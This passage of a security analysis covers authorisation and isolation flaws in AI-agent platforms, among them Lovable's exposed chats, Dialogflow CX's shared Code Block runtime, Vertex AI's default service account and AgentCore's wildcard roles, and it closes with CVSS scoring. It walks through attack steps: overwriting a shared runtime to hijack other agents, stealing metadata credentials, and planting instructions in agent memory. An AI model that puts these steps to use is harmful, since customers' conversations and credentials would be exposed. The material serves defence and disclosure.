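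A fairer test is whether strangers can get in when a customer follows the official instructions and changes nothing. If they can, the provider is at fault. Mage AI fails this test, and so does PraisonAI, whose sample settings opened the server to the network and left authentication off. Two other products that Microsoft examined, kagent (which runs agents on Kubernetes) and Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio, narrowly pass. They don't require a login by default, but they aren't reachable from the internet until someone exposes them.

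The standard definition of an insecure default is stricter. CIRCL's *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default* covers any insecure setting that the provider expects an installer or administrator to change, which could well include kagent's missing login. A practical argument for the stricter definition is that limiting software to local use protects it less than people expect. Paperclip, another platform for running agents, treated every request in its local mode as an administrator's. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* that a malicious web page could send such requests through the developer's browser and so run commands on the developer's machine.

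Langflow, the workflow builder in Intruder's scan, has user accounts and a login, but its default "auto-login" setting gave full administrator access to anyone who requested it. This is convenient on a laptop but unsafe on a public server. IBM, which publishes Langflow's security bulletins, recorded the default as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-9103, with a severity of 9.8, although Langflow's makers could have argued that customers should switch it off before going online.

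IBM made the better choice by calling the default a vulnerability. Customers can reasonably assume that a product with accounts and a login keeps strangers out, and one change by the provider protects every later installation. Calling it a vulnerability also put pressure on IBM to finish the repair. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that IBM disclosed in October 2026 that its earlier fixes had shortened the life of the administrator tokens, but the product still gave them to anonymous callers.

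Langflow also exposed agent activity directly through a missing authentication check (CVE-2026-10560). According to IBM, outsiders with a valid job number could read the events from a workflow run.

Clark advises PraisonAI's users to inspect their existing installations because, even after the default changes, a server started from the old sample settings keeps authentication off until its owner turns it on.

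## Access to one customer's conversations and files

To keep customers out of each other's data, a service has to check that a user is allowed to access each item they request. This is called object-level authorisation. Requiring a login isn't enough, because every customer has an account. For eleven weeks in early 2026, any user of the app-building service Lovable could read other customers' conversations with its AI. Several researchers reported the problem during that time, but Lovable's outside reviewers closed their reports.

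### One project number, two users

Suppose Nadia, a developer at Harrow Furniture, and Piet, who runs a bakery, both use a service where an AI agent builds websites. Nadia's project is number 7314. When she opens it, her browser sends that number and her access token to the server. The server returns the project's files and her conversation with the agent, including a database password she pasted in while trying to fix an error.

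Piet then logs in as himself and requests project 7314. The server has enough information to refuse, because the token identifies the caller as Piet and the project's record lists Nadia as the owner. But a service without object-level authorisation doesn't compare the caller with the owner, so it sends Piet the conversation, including the password.

Piet's start page lists only his own projects, which can make the service look safer than it is. MITRE's *CWE-639*, the standard entry for this weakness, describes the same mistake in a program that lists users' own invoices, where the developer assumed people would request only the invoices on their list. MITRE recommends checking the caller's rights at every access to data.

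MITRE also lists the term "horizontal authorization" for cases where two users have equal privileges and the service must prevent each from accessing the other's data. A service that strictly limits who is an administrator can still fail to keep these users' data separate.

The mistake is very common. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranked it first among the risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data, according to ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*. ISACA says this is because servers often don't keep full track of what a client is doing, so they rely on the numbers the client sends to decide what to open. OWASP calls the flaw "broken object level authorization", or BOLA, and much of the press coverage of Lovable used that term.

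### How Lovable's chats became readable again

Lovable is a Swedish company whose AI builds apps and websites from written requests. It stores each conversation with the project. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) explains that the service was deliberately open when it launched in November 2024. Anyone could read a public project's code and chats, or "remix" the project by making a copy to build on. Projects on the free plan were public by default, and users needed a paid plan to make one private.

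Lovable withdrew this access in stages during 2025. In March it stopped its API from returning public projects' chats and code, and stopped remixes from including the original chat. In May it barred enterprise customers from creating public projects. By November, new projects on every plan were private by default.

In February 2026 Lovable accidentally undid part of this. The Stack quotes the company as saying it re-enabled access to the chats "while unifying permissions in our backend". From 3 February to 20 April, any Lovable user with the link to a public project could potentially read its chat history and source code. Lovable says the flaw never affected private projects.

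If so, the service presumably still checked whether a project was public or private and refused strangers access to private ones, but applied a rule to public ones that Lovable had abandoned a year earlier. An automated test in which one user requests another's private project would have passed throughout those eleven weeks. To catch the mistake, a test would have had to request the chat of another user's *public* project and check that the service refused.

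On 20 April, a researcher who posts on X as @weezerOSINT made the problem public, and Lovable says it shipped a fix within two hours. It then began making all existing public projects private, except its official templates.

### What outsiders could read

The researcher and the company agree that a free account was enough to read other people's chats and code, but they disagree about much else.

| | The researcher | Lovable |
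|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | Every project created before November 2025 | Public projects only |
| Who could read them | Anyone with a free account | Any user with the project's link |
| What they could read | Source code, chats, database credentials, customer data | Source code and chats |
| Cause | Lovable protected new projects and left old ones open | A February change undid earlier protection |
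| First report | 3 March | 22 February |

The researcher's explanation of the cause rests on a comparison, quoted by The Stack, of two projects by the same developer. The service refused access to the one created in April 2026 but returned all the source code of the older one. The researcher concluded that Lovable had fixed the flaw for new projects only. Lovable's account suggests a simpler explanation, that the new project was private by default and the old one was public. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two projects probably differed in both age and visibility. "Every project" is probably an overstatement, since paying customers could make projects private before November 2025.

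The researcher has a better case than Lovable about what outsiders could read. Lovable accurately describes the exposure as chats and source code, but leaves out the people whose data could be reached using that code. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the source code contained credentials for Supabase, a hosted database service that many Lovable apps use. A stranger could use those credentials to access the app's own database. Glitchwire's *Lovable dev fixed a critical bug for new projects* reports that the researcher did this with a Danish nonprofit's admin panel and retrieved the names, employers and contact details of speakers, who may never have used Lovable.

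Dharampal-Hornby (2026), in *Lovable denies mass data breach*, adds that the researcher read one project's entire chat history and reported finding names, email addresses and dates of birth. Screenshots appeared to confirm this. HEAL Security makes the less well-supported claim that the service also returned the AI's reasoning and records of its tool use, which would make up most of a record of the agent's activity.

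The number of people affected is less certain. The day after the disclosure, Borecraft (2026), a small security site, reported that the researcher had demonstrated access to at least one live project with real credentials and real people's data. Borecraft had not independently reproduced the claim that the flaw affected old projects across the whole platform. Lovable has since confirmed the flaw for public projects without saying how many there were.

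Requiring readers to have a project's link may not have protected Lovable's users much. Glitchwire says the researcher could list other users' public projects, and Lovable used to display them on their owners' profile pages. Links can also become public in ways their owners don't expect. In October 2026 the security firm Clarock found more than 6,800 shared chats from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. TWiT's *How Meta Muse's AI Assistant Exposed Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that Muse put each chat's title in the part of the web address that computers look up to find a server, and databases that log such lookups had collected the addresses. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*, notes that finding the chats took no hacking expertise. Muse's users had at least pressed a share button, while the owner of an old Lovable project may have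 only accepted the default.

### Why reviewers closed the reports

Lovable receives reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a company whose staff assess researchers' findings and normally pass valid ones to the client's security team. Starting on 22 February, several researchers reported that the chats were readable. HackerOne's staff closed every report without passing it on.

The reviewers were following Lovable's instructions. The documents Lovable had given them had been out of date since March 2025 and still described other users' access to public projects' chats as intended behaviour. When the February change restored that access, the product matched the documents again, so a reviewer who carefully compared the report with them would have found no discrepancy.

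The researcher's version differs slightly. In the posts that The Stack quotes, Lovable marked the 3 March report as "triaged", meaning that someone had assessed it, and reviewers later marked another report as a duplicate. Press coverage put the delay at 48 days, counted from 3 March, but it was 57 days counted from the date Lovable gives for the first report.

That first report arrived 19 days after the exposure began, so a working review process could have ended the exposure within about three weeks. Lovable accepts responsibility for the outdated documents. It says it is changing its procedures so that any product change affecting access to user data automatically prompts an update to the reviewers' documents, and that its own security staff are reassessing all the reports. The new rule would have helped only if Lovable had applied it in 2025, when it deliberately closed access to the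 chats, because nobody at Lovable knew in February that access had changed.

### Is it a vulnerability if the project was public?

Lovable at first denied a breach. On 20 April it wrote on X, "We did not suffer a data breach", and blamed unclear documentation of what "public" meant. It then pointed to HackerOne's handling of the reports. By that evening it conceded that its first response had not properly addressed the mistake, and two days later it wrote that the researchers had "found a real issue".

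The first answer wasn't absurd. The choice between "Public" and "Private" appeared right in the chat box, and Lovable had modelled it on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. Everyone can read a public project on GitHub, and nobody calls that a leak. Other companies in the business make the same argument. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), a spokesperson named Brodie says a publicly accessible app is no more evidence of a breach than "a public webpage being visible online". ("Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI.)

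The GitHub comparison works better for code than for chats. A programmer chooses which files to put on GitHub, but Lovable's chat history contained everything the user had typed, including failed attempts and pasted error logs. Lovable also has one setting for who can open the project in the editor and another for who can visit the finished website, and the company says many people thought "public" referred to the website. Someone who wanted customers to see a bakery's opening hours could easily have left the project public without meaning to publish the chat. "Public" was also the default on the free plan, so the label is weak evidence that the owner had agreed to share anything.

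Until March 2025 Lovable's service worked as its makers intended. The design was poor, especially for people who had never programmed, but no access check failed, and misunderstanding alone did not make it a vulnerability. From 3 February 2026 the service let other users read these chats even though Lovable had decided they should not. That was a vulnerability by the company's own rule, whatever the owner had selected. Owners could presumably have switched their old projects to private, but they had little reason to, since Lovable had already closed the chats to other users.

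The argument is a little weaker for source code. People could still remix public projects after March 2025, and a copy of an app is of little use without its code. Some of the code that outsiders read in 2026 may therefore already have been available through remixing.

Lovable had disputed an earlier flaw on different grounds. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes weak database rules in websites built with Lovable, which let outsiders read or change the sites' data without logging in. Lovable objected that each customer is responsible for protecting the data in their own app. That is reasonable for professional developers, but harder to defend when the customer can't program and relied on Lovable's AI to build the app.

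The problem with customers' apps has continued since the April repair. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports on a study by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database entries to visitors who had not logged in, and 7,403 of those included email addresses. Many of the entries may be harmless, since a shop, for example, has to show its products to everyone. But the researchers also found more than 80,000 profiles from one forum and more than 200,000 chat messages. This data came from the finished apps and their databases, so repairing access to the editor could not have protected it.

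### Asana's leak between customers

Asana sells software that companies use to plan projects and assign tasks. On 1 May 2025 it released an MCP server, so that customers could ask questions about their work through an AI assistant. On 4 June it discovered that the server could show one organisation's data to another's users. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected and that the data included task details, comments and uploaded files.

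The bug appears to date from the first release, according to the security company UpGuard (2025), so the exposure would have lasted about five weeks. Asana took the server offline, and SANS's *NewsBites* reports that it stayed down until 17 June. Customers learned of the problem on 16 June.

Customers had to opt in to the MCP server, which limited the exposure. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, the leak also stayed within each user's scope of access, so it most likely exposed only data that a company's own MCP users could open. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data.

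Asana confirmed the leak, but Lyons, a reporter for *The Register*, notes that the company's incident report gave no details of the coding error. A missing ownership check could have caused the leak, as could a server that stored one customer's answer and reused it for another. This section includes the case because of its effect, since the mechanism is unproven.

Asana asked customers to review what they had recently obtained from the MCP server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. Other companies' data may have been hard to spot, because an AI assistant might include another company's task in a summary, where it is much less noticeable than an unfamiliar name at the top of a project page in a web browser.

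### Sending files to storage that someone else owns

In the Lovable case, the service didn't properly check who was asking for a customer's files. In September 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, disclosed a flaw in which software for its Security Agent failed to check who would receive a customer's files. Security Agent is a hosted agent service that reviews customers' code and tests their systems for weaknesses.

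Customers can have code reviewed through a plugin that packs it into an archive and uploads it to S3, Amazon's storage service. S3 keeps files in containers called buckets, and by default no two customers worldwide can have buckets with the same name. The plugin derived the bucket's name from the customer's account number, which AWS describes as publicly known. An outsider could therefore predict the name and register it first.

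If someone had done this to Harrow Furniture, Nadia's scan would have run as usual and the plugin would have sent Harrow's private code to the outsider's bucket. The plugin did not check that Harrow's account owned the bucket. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) warns that the archive could include credentials and "infrastructure state", a description of the customer's running systems. The first CVE covers the plugin, and the second covers an MCP server with the same flaw.

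Unlike Lovable's users, AWS's customers had to install the fix themselves. Version 1.1.0 of the plugin and version 0.2.0 of the MCP server add the missing check. Upgrading doesn't free a bucket name that an outsider has already taken, so AWS also tells customers to confirm that they own the bucket, or to create it before first using the tool.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-87912* (2026), a page from a vulnerability-tracking service, rates the plugin flaw as medium severity and listed no known exploitation as of late October. Its AI-suggested advice is to check the bucket for the scan's *output*, but AWS's bulletin refers to the *input* bucket, which receives the source code. A customer who followed OffSeq's advice could check the wrong bucket and feel reassured.

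AWS had seen this kind of mistake before. Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* describes flaws involving predictable storage names that Aqua found in six AWS services in February 2024. AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) later disclosed a missing ownership check in a toolkit for AgentCore, its platform for running customers' agents. An outsider could insert code while the toolkit was building an agent, and AgentCore would then run that code.

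AWS's S3 documentation page *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* warns against relying on naming conventions for "security verification purposes". The Security Agent plugin did roughly that when it treated a bucket with the expected name as the customer's own. In March 2026, AWS began letting customers create buckets in a namespace reserved for their own account, where nobody else can take the name (*Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). The feature is opt-in, so a tool that doesn't use it still has to check who owns the buckets.

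## Agents that share a runtime or an identity

A company that keeps outsiders away from its agents may still have trouble isolating the agents from each other. Suppose Harrow Furniture runs two agents in its account with a cloud provider. One answers shoppers' questions about deliveries, and half the marketing team can edit it. The other answers employees' questions about their pay, and only two people in the personnel office can edit it. Reports published in 2026 on two Google services and one Amazon service showed that, in a setup like this, a marketing assistant who can edit the delivery agent could also gain access to the pay agent's conversations.

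The assumption depends on two kinds of separation. *Runtime isolation* means one agent's code can't read or change another agent's files, memory or running programs. *Identity isolation* means each agent acts under its own cloud account, with permissions that cover only its own data.

Harrow's two agents need separate runtimes and separate identities. If they share a runtime, code added to the delivery agent may be able to read the pay conversations as they pass through, regardless of anyone's permissions. If they run on separate machines but use the same account, the delivery agent can request the pay conversations, and the cloud will send them because the account has permission to read them.

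### One runtime for every chatbot in a project

Dialogflow CX is Google's platform for building chatbots and voice assistants, which companies use for customer support, banking and health care. Developers can add pieces of Python code, called Code Blocks, to the playbook an agent follows in a conversation. A Code Block might check that a shopper has typed a valid order number. Google runs this code in an environment that its customers can't see or control.

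*Rogue Agent* (July 2026), a report by the data security company Varonis, describes how all the agents that used Code Blocks in the same project shared one such environment. (A project is Google's unit for grouping a customer's cloud resources.) When an agent reached a Code Block, a Google program combined the developer's code with set-up code and ran the result. The set-up code gave the Code Block the full conversation so far, details of the session, and a way to reply to the user.

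An agent's own code can reasonably have these things, but the file containing Google's program was in the same environment, where any Code Block could overwrite it. Someone who could edit one agent could therefore replace Google's program with an altered version, which would run the Code Blocks of every other agent in the project.

At Harrow, the marketing assistant's altered program would receive the pay conversation each time the pay agent ran a Code Block. The program could copy the conversation to an outside server, or reply in the pay agent's name and ask the employee to confirm a password. The marketing assistant could then restore the original Code Block so that the delivery agent's settings looked normal while the altered program kept running. Google's logs did not record the replacement.

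The attacker first needed permission to edit the playbooks of one agent that used Code Blocks. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that the attacker would realistically be a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. The flaw affected only agents with Code Blocks, because other agents didn't use the shared environment, so Varonis slightly overstates its reach in writing of "every agent in the same GCP project". Varonis tested only its own Google Cloud environment and does not report reaching another customer's project.

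Within those limits, the fault was Google's. Harrow could have limited the marketing team's editing permission to the delivery agent, as Google allows, and still been exposed. VPC Service Controls, a Google feature that stops data from leaving a protected group of services, would not have helped either, because the shared environment was outside the protected group and could connect to any address on the internet.

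Running each agent in its own environment would have isolated the agents from each other. Making the file read-only would have stopped this attack but left the agents in a shared environment. Blocking outside connections would have made it harder to copy conversations out, but the altered program could still have sent users false messages.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Varonis gives no details of either fix, so it's unclear from the report whether Google gave each agent its own environment or only secured the shared one.

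Neither Google nor Varonis knows of any attack that used the flaw. A Google Cloud spokesperson says in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* that "no customer action is required", but Varonis writes that both companies recommend checking past changes to playbooks. Both statements can be true, because customers have nothing to install, but only that check might tell them whether someone used the flaw before the repair.

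### One account for every agent

Varonis also reported that Code Blocks could contact the metadata service, an internal address where a program running in Google's cloud can get credentials for its own account. Varonis argues that an environment built to run customers' code should never be able to reach this service. The consequences were small in Dialogflow CX because the account had few permissions, but the equivalent account on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems, had many more.

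Agent Runtime, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' agents, was called Agent Engine when researchers examined it. By default, all the agents in a project act under one account that Google creates and manages. Google calls this account a "service agent", but it is not an AI agent.

*Double Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what someone in control of one agent could do with this default account. The researchers deployed their own agent with a tool that fetched the account's credentials and included them in the agent's reply. The credentials let them read everything in the project's Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service. A company might keep contracts, backups or customer lists there that are unrelated to its agents.

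Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, had described a similar route in *Double Agent* in January. They started with permission to update an existing agent and hid code in its currency conversion tool. When someone triggered the tool, the code gave them control of the machine and then the default account's credentials.

According to Shparaga and Hasson, the account could read the files in storage, every chat session in the project, and every memory that the agents had saved. If Harrow's agents ran on Vertex AI with the default settings, the marketing assistant could read the pay conversations. The account also had permission to update sessions and full permissions on memories, so the assistant could presumably change what the pay agent remembered about an employee.

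Neither team had to break into another agent's machine, so better runtime isolation would not have stopped them.

Unit 42 found that the account also had excess access to private software images (packaged copies of programs) that belonged to Google, which it could download. Altering the images Google uses in production would have been a way to attack other customers, but Google told the researchers that the account can't do this. The account's excess access also included credentials that were valid for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but by default it had no permission to open a company's data there.

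Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended", though it passed their report to its product team. After hearing from Unit 42, it revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also advised customers to create their own service account with only the permissions their agents need.

This advice limits what the agents can access, but doesn't necessarily separate them. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, service accounts are shared across the agents a customer deploys. If Harrow ran both agents under one account that could read delivery and pay data, the delivery agent could still read the pay data. To prevent this, Harrow would need a separate account for each agent.

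Google now offers this too, calls it "agent identity", and recommends it over service accounts. By default, an agent deployed this way can open only its own sessions, memories and sandboxes (closed-off spaces for running code). According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the agent's credentials also work only from its own runtime, so using copies of them elsewhere, as Unit 42 did, should fail. Malicious code inside the agent could still use them from that runtime, so the narrower permissions are the more important change. But customers have to request an agent identity when they deploy an agent, and those who don't specify an account still get the shared one.

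### Separate roles with the same permissions

On Amazon's AgentCore platform, the agents had separate identities but weren't isolated from each other. The cause was AWS's starter toolkit, a program that sets up a new agent with a few commands. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* explains that if the developer doesn't name a role for the agent to act under, the toolkit creates one. Part of the role's name comes from the agent's name, so Harrow's delivery and pay agents would each get their own role.

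Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in April 2026, found that these roles' permissions covered every AgentCore agent in the customer's AWS account, a result the researchers called "Agent God Mode".

A permission rule on AWS names an action and the resources on which the agent may perform it. The names of resources look like file paths, and an asterisk, or wildcard, stands for any text. A scoped rule names the particular resource the agent needs. Simplified, the two possibilities for Harrow's delivery agent look like this:

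| | Wildcard rule | Scoped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read memory | Read memory |
| Resource | *memory/\** | *memory/delivery* |
| Delivery agent's memory | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay agent's memory | Allowed | Refused |
| Memory of an agent Harrow adds next year | Allowed | Refused |

The last row is easy to overlook because a rule can expose more over time without anyone changing it. Harrow might have reviewed the wildcard rule when the delivery agent was its only agent, and correctly found that it exposed nothing else. Once the pay agent goes live, the same rule also covers that agent's memory.

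An asterisk in a permission rule can be appropriate. In the sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, the logging rule places the asterisk after the agent's name, which limits the rule to that agent's logs. Another rule in the sample lets the agent download any software image stored in the account's chosen region. For production, AWS's toolkit guide recommends limiting the image rule to the store that holds one agent's image.

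The toolkit's roles had wildcards in their rules for memory, software images, running other agents, and using code interpreters, which are sandboxes where agents run code they have written. Each interpreter has its own role, so an agent could gain permissions by finding one with a more powerful role.

Reading another agent's memory still required its identifier, which ends in a hard-to-guess string. But the image rule allowed Unit 42 to download another agent's image, and a file inside it contained the identifier. An attacker who controlled one agent with a role from the toolkit could therefore use that role to obtain everything else they needed.

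Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, repeated the attack in June using two test agents, one as attacker and one as victim. One request returned the victim's conversation history, including API credentials and exchanges with customer support. These were presumably test data, so the result shows that the attack can expose such data, but not that any real data was exposed. Torkura also planted an instruction in the victim's memory, where it remained for later sessions. Torkura's company, Mitigant, sells this test as a product, but the result agrees with Unit 42's.

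AgentCore runs each session in its own small virtual machine, and this isolation worked as designed. The attack succeeded without breaking out of a virtual machine because AWS's permission system approved every request.

### Taking over the first agent

All these researchers first gave themselves control of an agent, or permission to edit one. A real attacker would have to obtain that access, and some companies make this easier than they realise.

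Harrow might let a dozen people edit the delivery agent because the work seems to mostly involve wording. But in Dialogflow CX, anyone with permission to edit a playbook could also add code. The Hacker News therefore advises companies to treat permission to edit an agent as permission to run code.

Shparaga and Hasson found a more surprising example in another part of Vertex AI, though it didn't involve agents. That part runs Ray, a system for spreading computing work over many machines. A user with the read-only "Viewer" role could open a command line with full control of the main machine in a Ray cluster, then get credentials for reading and writing the project's stored data. A company that limited a contractor to viewing would hardly expect this. Google said this behavior was also "working as intended."

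An attacker might not need an employee's account. Unit 42 warns that people could share ready-made agents that look useful but contain hidden code, and a company that deployed one would hand over control. It gives no example of this happening on Vertex AI, though developers often reuse code from strangers.

Prompt injection, in which planted text misleads the model, would usually give an attacker less control than malicious code inside the agent, which can use any permission the agent's role has. If the delivery agent's only tool looks up delivery dates, no message can make it download another agent's image, even if its role would allow that. An agent that can run commands of its own choosing falls somewhere between these cases and is probably the most worrying.

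These starting conditions make the cases less urgent than the April flaw in Azure SRE Agent, which anyone with a free account could exploit. The flaws can still cause harm, because companies separate their agents to limit how much data one dishonest employee or one stolen password can expose.

### Who should narrow a broad default?

AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles have a "flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system". It updated its documentation to warn that the roles are for development and testing. On this view, the customer is responsible for broad default permissions that the provider has documented, because the customer owns the role and can inspect and replace it.

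The providers have a reasonable case. No access check failed on Vertex AI or AgentCore as one did at Lovable, because each account used permissions it had. The permissions weren't secret, and Unit 42's report reproduces the Vertex AI list from Google's documentation. A provider also can't know in advance what every agent will need. AWS similarly says that no single minimal set of permissions for deploying agents with its newer tool suits every project.

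The opposing argument is that defaults largely determine what companies deploy. The security company AppSec Labs says companies are rushing to put agents into production with a kit that appeals to them because it is ready to use. It is unimpressed that AWS responded by updating its documentation. Torkura points out that companies that missed the warning are exposed in production.

Neither Torkura nor Unit 42 measured how many live agents use the toolkit's roles, so the size of the problem on AgentCore is unknown. But companies do run software with unsafe defaults, as the attacks on Mage AI installations showed.

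The timing also weakens the providers' defence. AWS added its warning after Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025, and Google's fuller explanation also followed Unit 42's research. Customers who had deployed agents earlier could have studied the permissions themselves, but it is hard to blame them for missing the problem before these explanations were available.

For AgentCore, the critics have the better argument on memory and images. The toolkit could create an agent's memory store and image repository itself, so it could have limited the role's access to them by name without adding work for developers. The few developers who wanted an agent to read another's memory could have added that permission. The broad rules on running other agents are easier to justify, since the toolkit had no way to determine which agents a developer planned to connect.

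Storage on Vertex AI is a harder case, because many agents need some of a company's files and Google can't guess which ones. Google's position has a different weakness, which looks more like a missing authorisation check than a generous default. Its set-up page says a developer needs permission to use a custom service account before deploying an agent under it. For reaching the default account, Shparaga and Hasson name only the right to update an agent as the starting point. A developer can therefore gain the powers of an account stronger than their own without anyone having decided to allow it.

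Google treated a comparable problem in Dialogflow as a flaw. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) describes how people with permission to edit an agent's tools could use the identity of Google's service account to run cloud programs they were not authorized to run. Google rated the report S1 for severity, paid a bounty and marked the issue as fixed in October 2025.

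With both Dialogflow and Vertex AI, someone trusted to edit one agent ends up with powers that Harrow never granted. Google could answer that Dialogflow misused the account's identity, whereas code deployed on Vertex AI is supposed to run under the account. That technical difference is real, but it would matter little to Harrow.

AWS, too, fixed one problem in the starter toolkit and documented the other, the wildcard roles. In March 2026 it issued a security bulletin about the toolkit's failure to check who owned a storage bucket, and told customers to upgrade to version 0.1.13 (AWS, 2026). That flaw could let in an outsider, while the wildcard roles helped only someone who already controlled an agent. This difference is a good reason to fix the bucket check first, but it doesn't justify leaving the wildcard roles in place.

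SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, an analysis by another security company, calls the roles a failure of authorisation design and "not a single patchable bug". This is only partly right. AWS could have released a version of the toolkit that wrote scoped roles for new agents. Repairing the roles already in customers' accounts would have been harder, because some agents might have come to depend on the extra permissions. The longer a broad default stays in place, the more roles customers must later find and replace themselves. AWS now recommends its newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects, but moving to it wouldn't by itself narrow a role that an existing agent still uses.

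Google can fix this more easily because it has already built the safer option, agent identity. Google Cloud labelled it a preview feature in an earlier version of its set-up page, which was a fair reason not to require it for everyone. Google now recommends it on that page without the label, though some related features may still be in preview. Google could make agent identity the default for new agents and leave existing ones on the shared account until their owners are ready to move them.

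## How severity is scored

The April flaw in Azure SRE Agent has two published severity scores, 8.6 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Both scores use the same formula but differ in one of its eight inputs.

The formula is version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports computer security response teams. A scorer picks a value for each of eight properties of the flaw, and the formula converts those values into a base score. FIRST's committee sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels by judgement, then adjusted the formula's constants until it roughly reproduced those levels, accepting deviations of up to half a point. The constants therefore have no meaning of their own, and a difference of a tenth or two of a point between two flaws' scores means very little.

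### The April flaw by hand

Four of the properties describe how easy the flaw is to exploit and three describe the harm. The eighth, Scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

| Property | Value for CVE-2026-32173 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed (Microsoft), Unchanged (NVD) | Selects the formula |
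| Confidentiality loss | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity loss | None | 0 |
| Availability loss | None | 0 |

Exploitability is a constant multiplied by the first four numbers:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The formula then combines the three losses. Only confidentiality contributes here:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

With Scope unchanged, the rest is short:

- Impact: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
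- Base score: 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, which rounds up to **7.5**

With Scope changed, the formula uses different constants and adds 8% at the end:

- Impact: 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.993
- Base score: 1.08 × (3.887 + 3.993) = 8.510, which rounds up to **8.6**

CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth. Ordinary rounding would have given Microsoft's version 8.5.

Microsoft had the 8.6 score in its record by 3 April, the day after publication, and kept it when it updated the record in May. The copy of the entry at cve.yack.one attributes the 7.5 score to the NVD. According to Genevois Informatique's tracking page, the NVD last changed its own entry on 6 April. Neither organisation published a reason for its choice of Scope.

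Such disagreements are common. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared the NVD's scores with those of 288 organisations that issue CVE numbers. Depending on the measure, 73% or 48% of the organisations disagreed with the NVD on at least one property in most of the flaws they had rated. Software vendors often gave higher scores, as Microsoft did here. The most frequent disagreements were about complexity, user interaction and impact. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 individual CVSS users and found that they also rated some properties of very common types of flaw inconsistently.

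### Whose systems did the flaw affect?

Scope changes when a flaw in something that one security authority controls affects something that another controls. "Security authority" is FIRST's term for a mechanism that controls access to a set of resources, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox.

When the stranger from Brightwater watched Harrow Furniture's agent, the flaw was in the gateway, which broadcast the agent's activity record. Azure SRE Agent controls who may read that record, so the flaw and the loss arguably fall under one authority and Scope is unchanged. One of FIRST's examples supports this reading, because it treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application, even if the database has its own access rules.

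But the record contained many copies of data from elsewhere, including Harrow's app settings. Those settings belong to Harrow's Azure subscription, where Harrow's role assignments control who may list them, and Azure would have refused a direct request from the stranger. FIRST also states the test more plainly, as whether the impact "breaches a security/trust boundary", and the line between two tenants is surely such a boundary.

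Microsoft's answer seems better, because a base score should reflect a reasonable worst case across customers, and Azure SRE Agent is built to read other systems. The case for Changed would be much weaker for a hosted agent that only answered questions from its own help pages, even if its gateway had the same flaw. The scorer therefore has to judge what information the agent usually handles, which is hard to do from a one-sentence description of the flaw.

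Changing Scope because of leaked credentials also risks counting the same harm twice. FIRST's example of a high confidentiality loss is an attacker who steals an administrator's password. A scorer can therefore count leaked credentials under confidentiality, leave Scope unchanged and reach the NVD's score of 7.5.

### Is a free account a privilege?

Microsoft and the NVD agreed that the attacker needed no privileges, yet the attacker did need an account in Microsoft's directory. If that account counts as a low privilege, its number falls from 0.85 to 0.62, or to 0.68 with Scope changed. Exploitability drops to 2.835 or 3.110, and the flaw has four possible scores:

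| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| No privileges required | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Low privileges required | 6.5 | 7.7 |

The lowest of these would move the flaw from the "High" band to "Medium".

CVSS version 3.1 has no rule about accounts that anyone can get for free. It rates the privileges required as "Low" if the attacker needs "basic user capabilities", which normally affect only a user's own settings and files. It rates them as "None" if the attacker is unauthorised before the attack and needs no access to the vulnerable system's settings or files. By those definitions "None" is right, because the stranger's account had no agent, role or files in Azure SRE Agent.

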